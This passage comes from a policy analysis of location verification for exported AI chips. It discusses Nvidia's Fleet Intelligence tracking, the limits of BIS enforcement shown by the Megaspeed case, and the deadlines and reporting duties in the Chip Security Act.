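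However, the H20 dispute is weak evidence about how tracking would affect sales. Tang and Tran found that permission to sell H200s did not seem to alter China's push to develop its own chips. If Beijing is going to favour domestic suppliers anyway, Nvidia will lose few sales there because of tracking.

The risk of losing buyers to Chinese suppliers is more serious in places like Malaysia and Thailand, where buyers can choose. To switch, they would need a Chinese supplier with enough chips to sell. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, which suggests its legitimate supply fell well short of what it wanted. Nvidia presumably expects most overseas neoclouds to accept its Fleet Intelligence requirement, or thinks losing a few is better than the restrictions Congress might otherwise impose. As Chinese chips improve, buyers may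 become less willing to accept tracking.

Supporters of verification argue that it could increase exports. A regulator that can check where chips are has less reason to refuse a licence, which matters more now that many buyers in Southeast Asia need one. Five years of checks at $12.50 a year cost $62.50. A $30,000 chip that loses its value evenly over five years loses about $16 a day, so tracking would pay for itself if it got the licence approved four days sooner. Buyers would benefit only if BIS approved more licences, or approved them faster, for those who can prove where their chips are, rather than just adding tracking to the existing conditions.

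### Whose estimates

Many of the people arguing about these costs have money at stake. GeoComply, which sells location verification, published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* with the American Security Fund. The paper praises the Chip Security Act and predicts that location verification would probably become the main monitoring technique under it. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* offers compliance teams a product demonstration. The joint paper may be right about the technology, but a vendor is a poor source on whether the benefits justify the cost.

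Chipmakers have the opposite interest. The trade groups that called the Act's tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 represent companies that profit from selling more chips. Nvidia has also played down the problem, telling journalists that building large data centres from smuggled chips is neither technically nor economically feasible. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, which would be about a third of the country's total computing power.

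Nvidia's role in a tracking system would create another conflict of interest. Avellar proposes that chipmakers set up the landmark servers. A chipmaker that also records the results would have a reason to be lenient with its biggest customers. Independent auditors would help, but BIS would first have to create a way to accredit them.

Congress has limited time to assess these claims. Newsroom America reports that the Act is one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the annual defence bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticises the Act, argues that this route is inhibiting debate.

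### The smuggling that never happens

As Feldgoise acknowledges, nobody can know how much location checks deter smuggling. This is a serious problem for any comparison based on chips found per dollar, because a successful deterrent leaves fewer chips to find.

In the 500-site example, suppose landmarks cost $12.5 million a year, a visit costs $20,000, and 40 of the 50 cheating sites stop cheating once tracking begins. Pings would then find 3,600 diverted chips instead of 18,000, at nearly the same total cost. The number found per dollar would fall by almost four-fifths even though diversion had fallen by 80%, and it would be zero if an announcement deterred every smuggler.

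A fall in detections could also mean that smugglers had become better at hiding, or had moved to countries and buyers that the system doesn't cover. BIS could partly test this by introducing checks in Malaysia a year before Thailand and comparing the two. If suspicious orders fell in Malaysia and rose in Thailand, the smugglers had probably moved. If orders fell in Malaysia and stayed level in Thailand, some smugglers may have given up or started buying through American companies, as Hsu did.

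## The enforcement record: the exporting government as verifier

A location check reduces smuggling only if somebody follows up on the chips that fail it. In the United States, that is mainly the job of BIS. Its parent department and some of its former officials give very different accounts of how well it has done this.

### Who does the verifier's work

A verifier has to issue and revoke the chips' keys, keep a list of who should have which chip, run the landmark servers, receive the results, investigate alarms and penalise violators. Nvidia does most of the technical work for its own chips, while the government has most of the legal powers.

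| Task | Who does it now | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue keys and revoke leaked ones | Nvidia | Outside audits of how it does this |
| List which chip should be where | Nvidia and the server makers for first sales, BIS for licensed exports | Records of resales and of sales inside the United States |
| Run the landmark servers | Nvidia, for enrolled GPUs | A second operator that can repeat the measurements |
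| Receive the results | Nvidia and its customer | A direct feed to BIS, which Nvidia has not announced |
| Investigate a late or missing reply | Nvidia through site visits, BIS through end-use checks, the FBI in criminal cases | More inspectors abroad |
| Penalise violators | Nvidia by refusing to sell, BIS by blacklisting and fines, the Justice Department by prosecuting | A deadline for deciding |

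BIS therefore depends on a company that profits from the sales under scrutiny, as it did before Fleet Intelligence existed. According to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in December 2024 to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked big distributors, including Super Micro and Dell, to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors now allege that in roughly the same period a co-founder of Super Micro was helping Company-1 get its orders approved.

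Jensen Huang has defended this kind of self-policing, saying that Nvidia's customers want to keep buying its technology and so "monitor themselves very carefully" (Stephen Nellis, Reuters). That is much less plausible for a shell company than for a neocloud that wants more chips. After the Super Micro-linked indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that BIS could no longer base licences on assurances from executives with money at stake (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider*, 2026). Their letter cites BIS guidance that treats "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer, as an aggravating factor.

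### What BIS can do abroad

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad. It has typically made a little over a thousand end-use checks a year. These resources must cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. CNAS noted in 2023 that a single officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have more staff now, but in 2025 Transformer described its resources as extremely constrained.

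If BIS devoted 100 of a thousand annual checks to AI chips, it could barely cover the 90 sites that pings flagged in the earlier example of 500. That is about two visits a week, a lot for one officer who also has to check the region's other imports.

American agents need the host government's agreement and, in practice, the operator's cooperation to enter a data centre in Johor. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List under a policy it adopted in October 2022, and exporters must then take extra steps before selling to the company. After another 60 days, BIS can put it on the Entity List.

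This threat works against a neocloud that buys in its own name, but it does little against the final buyer of smuggled chips in China, whose name never appeared on the order. Inspections can also fail when the host allows them. Prosecutors say the Commerce inspectors who visited Company-1's warehouse in December 2025 saw replicas.

### Two years of Megaspeed

BIS's handling of Megaspeed is the best-documented example of what happens after a warning. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed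 its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Up to this point, the record looks fairly good. BIS found a suspect without relying on the chips, got into the building and questioned the person in charge. But it did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit and a week after the joint statement.

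Most of what the public knows about the months between comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises their allegations. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had permitted the contact. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later in 2025 Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

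*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the pause with the lawyer's emails. The order of events is consistent with that connection but doesn't establish it, and a request from the Justice Department would also explain the pause. Prosecutors sometimes ask a regulator to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but federal agents had already visited this suspect, so there was little secrecy left to protect. A Commerce spokesperson told reporters that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure.

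The delay may have had practical consequences. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed did not bind other suppliers, and Megaspeed's records show the $804 million order with Aivres a month later. If BIS had blacklisted Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary in June 2025, Aivres would have needed a licence to fill that order.

Members of the administration have publicly disagreed about the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner and said that "Commerce has the pen", meaning the decision was Commerce's to make. President Trump defended Lutnick but said "He might have delayed it."

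Singapore also says it got little help from the United States. It asked for assistance with its own inquiry in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report relayed by Public Trust Tracker. Studies of location verification discuss at length the risk that importing governments won't cooperate. Singapore did help with an inspection, but it may be slower to help again if it feels it got little in return.

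### Whether anyone warned Nvidia

BIS can stop sales to a suspicious customer before it has proved anything. It does this by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence to ship to that customer. From then on, the seller can't claim it didn't know.

Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and voluntarily stopped selling to the company. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, points out that this makes Jensen Huang's defence easier and Lutnick's position harder. If Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never told Nvidia to stop, Nvidia could lawfully have kept selling unless it knew of diversion. Nvidia learned from the May 2025 request for records that investigators were interested, but the request did not prohibit a sale.

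Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its security concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025 and told the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. The list should show whether BIS sent a formal warning, but it won't include what officials told Nvidia by phone.

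It is just as unclear what Nvidia knows. House investigators interviewed Jensen Huang for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. According to the committee's Republican majority, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, how much it had earned from it or why it had stopped selling. A chief executive need not know these details, but somebody at Nvidia should, and a chip registry would give the number of chips within minutes. Meeks says Huang also agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after earlier statements denying it.

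### The cases that reportedly stalled

On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) made the much broader allegation that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. It said investigators became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. A former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report's main claims. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had relayed other former officials' allegations of chaos, micromanagement and failure to act on evidence of smuggling.

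Lutnick's spokesperson called the latest allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). In their joint statement, issued before the December report, the departments said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and that Commerce's penalties across all export-control cases were 18 times those under the Biden administration.

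Both accounts could be largely accurate. If investigators did take their cases to the FBI, that may be why some of the six prosecutions went ahead. There could also be dozens of other investigations that did not lead to charges. The penalty figure is weak evidence about AI chips because it covers every kind of export, and one or two very large settlements can multiply an annual total. The former employees may have grievances, and the cases that stalled were not necessarily strong. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and the records that Scott told Commerce to keep would be better evidence than anything said so far.

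BIS already knew that smuggling was happening. Kessler said that BIS catches significant smuggling and fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg", and David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, testified that smuggling "is going on" and is among the agency's top priorities. Senator Cotton's office quoted both in March 2026. With dozens of cases already open, the agency would gain little from more alerts unless it also had the staff and permission to pursue them.

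Hardware checks would still make delay easier to see. An informant's tip may leave little trace if nobody acts on it. If a system records that fifty servers stopped replying on 1 May and that BIS received the alert on 2 May, an inspector general or a congressional committee can later see how long BIS took to act. This works only if someone outside BIS and Nvidia holds a copy of the log.

### The Chip Security Act

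The Chip Security Act would turn location verification from a company policy into a legal duty. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce much more time. Rehman compared the two texts:

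| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | It must | It may, within two years of the assessment |

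If the President signed this version at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Commerce could move much faster.

The mechanism Commerce chooses must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. A reluctant secretary could use that wording to choose only periodic inventories. That choice would be hard to justify now that Nvidia is making its own timing checks compulsory for overseas neoclouds.

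The reporting duty may matter more than the choice of mechanism. BIS would have to be told whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should. Under Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia has described it, BIS may see nothing until it asks. The repair period needs to be set carefully, though. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 3% were not responding at any moment, immediate reporting would produce 30,000 cases. If nine in ten of those chips responded again within a month, a 30-day period would cut this to 3,000, and BIS could start with cases where whole servers had stopped responding together.

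The committee's version also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory. Without it, BIS would have to rely on exporters for the number of chips that should be reporting, and exporters are the companies the duty is supposed to bind.

The bill has come close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three chip measures to the defence bill. Scott gave the last missing approval on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026; *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text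 by 4 December, so the March deadlines and the choice of mechanisms could still change.

The measures are not law yet, and a similar one failed at this stage in 2025. Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act, another chip export measure, from that year's defence bill. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks complained that Huang now appeared to support legislation Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing. Huang did not recall the earlier remark Banks attributed to him, but acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

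One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. It would also address remote access. The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Of these measures, the 30-day review is the most relevant to verification because it would give Congress, and not only Commerce, a say before a questionable sale goes ahead.

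### The right place and the wrong user

Suppose a company in Hangzhou rents 2,248 eight-chip H200 servers from a neocloud in Malaysia and uses them over the internet. That is the number of servers in the order that Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded. All 17,984 chips still respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 ms, their certificates are valid, their firmware is unaltered, and a visiting inspector finds every one of them in its rack.

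No hardware check described so far would detect this, because neither the signature nor the delay depends on who is paying. Renting chips can be nearly as useful to the customer as owning them, since training a model doesn't require possessing the chips.

BIS's November rule addresses this by requiring a licence once the computing power supplied to such customers reaches a combined TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers, would reach the threshold. The example above is about 24 times that threshold.

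The rule applies according to where the customer is headquartered, so renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid it. But a customer can hide its ownership just as a buyer can. A shell company could rent the chips in its own name and pass the access on to somebody else, without having to store, ship or relabel any hardware.

Tenants can also change after export. A neocloud might import its chips for a Japanese customer in January and rent them to a Chinese one in March. It would need a licence for the new arrangement, but customs would have no shipment to stop. Changing who can log in to 95 servers takes minutes, compared with the days or weeks needed to move them to Shenzhen.

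Avellar proposes audits of computing use, and a regulator could require operators to accept them as a condition of renewing an operating licence. The chip still couldn't identify its user, but an operator that refused the audit would be unable to use its machines.

BIS has a good opportunity to require location checks before the Chip Security Act takes effect, because the same rule requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS can attach conditions to a licence. It could require a signed reply from every chip on arrival, a landmark close enough to rule out a location in China, and the operator's consent to visits at short notice. This depends on BIS examining the applications properly. Meeks accuses the administration of failing to vet H200 licence applications carefully, and the new requirement will send many more applications to the same agency.

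The coverage also has gaps. India appears as a transit country in C4ADS's trade records but is not among the five, so some traffic may move there. A careful smuggling ring might also try to use the exemption for buyers with an American parent, since the Houston and Tampa cases showed how easily smugglers can set up an American company. BIS would have to check the parent as closely as the subsidiary.

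### Verification without a treaty

In arms control, states usually negotiate inspections and accept them in return for something. The United States can skip the negotiation because it controls products that other countries want. It can require buyers of the next generation of chips to accept pings and visits, and cut off any who refuse. It doesn't have to let anyone inspect American data centres in exchange.

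This is an advantage over a treaty, which might take years. Nvidia already uses the same leverage to require Fleet Intelligence. The leverage is weakest over buyers who have all the chips they need, can get more from smugglers, or could switch to a Chinese supplier. It also does little about chips already sold.

Refusing sales to a whole country is a clumsy way to use that leverage. It hurts honest operators and American sellers, so officials will hesitate to do it, and importing governments will know this. The November rule's threat of import restrictions has the same weakness. BIS's threats would be more credible if it refused licences one site at a time. It could turn down a data centre that won't allow a landmark nearby while approving a neighbouring competitor, and local businesses would then complain to their own government.

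Importing governments have reasons to object to monitoring even if they have nothing to hide. They may not want a foreign agency, or an American company acting for it, to keep a daily record of where their computing power is. They cannot monitor American facilities in the same way, and the US government can change its terms after they have built the data centres. Sharing the results with them would help. Singapore might accept monitoring more readily if its own police also received the alerts about chips in Singapore, and it could then act under its own fraud laws without waiting for US action. But the alerts would also warn a complicit government, so BIS would have to decide country by country whether to share them.

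A one-sided system also lacks the other parties to a treaty, who would notice a missed inspection and complain. The verifier here is the US government, which may want to sell more chips, keep trade talks with Beijing calm or avoid embarrassing a large American company. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards US chip companies' market share. In the same article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. The licensed H200 sales that followed support his doubt, while the November rules and the Megaspeed blacklisting count against it.

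Splitting up the verifier's tasks would limit the damage one reluctant official can do. If alerts went to the Justice Department and a congressional committee as well as BIS, a commerce secretary could not stop a case by ignoring it. The CBS account offers some support for this: investigators who thought their cases were stalling at Commerce reportedly kept them going by taking them to the FBI. Publishing the number of unresolved alerts each quarter would also help, without revealing anything about individual customers.

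With operating licences, a diverted chip would stop working even if the verifier did nothing. An administration that wanted to ignore diversion could still renew every licence automatically, but it would have to sign each one, including those for chips that had failed their location checks. Petrie's proposal that two-thirds of a group of regulators sign each licence would make this even harder, especially if some of them answered to Congress or to an allied government. It would also give those regulators a say in whether other countries' data centres keep running, the power that importing governments are least likely to accept.
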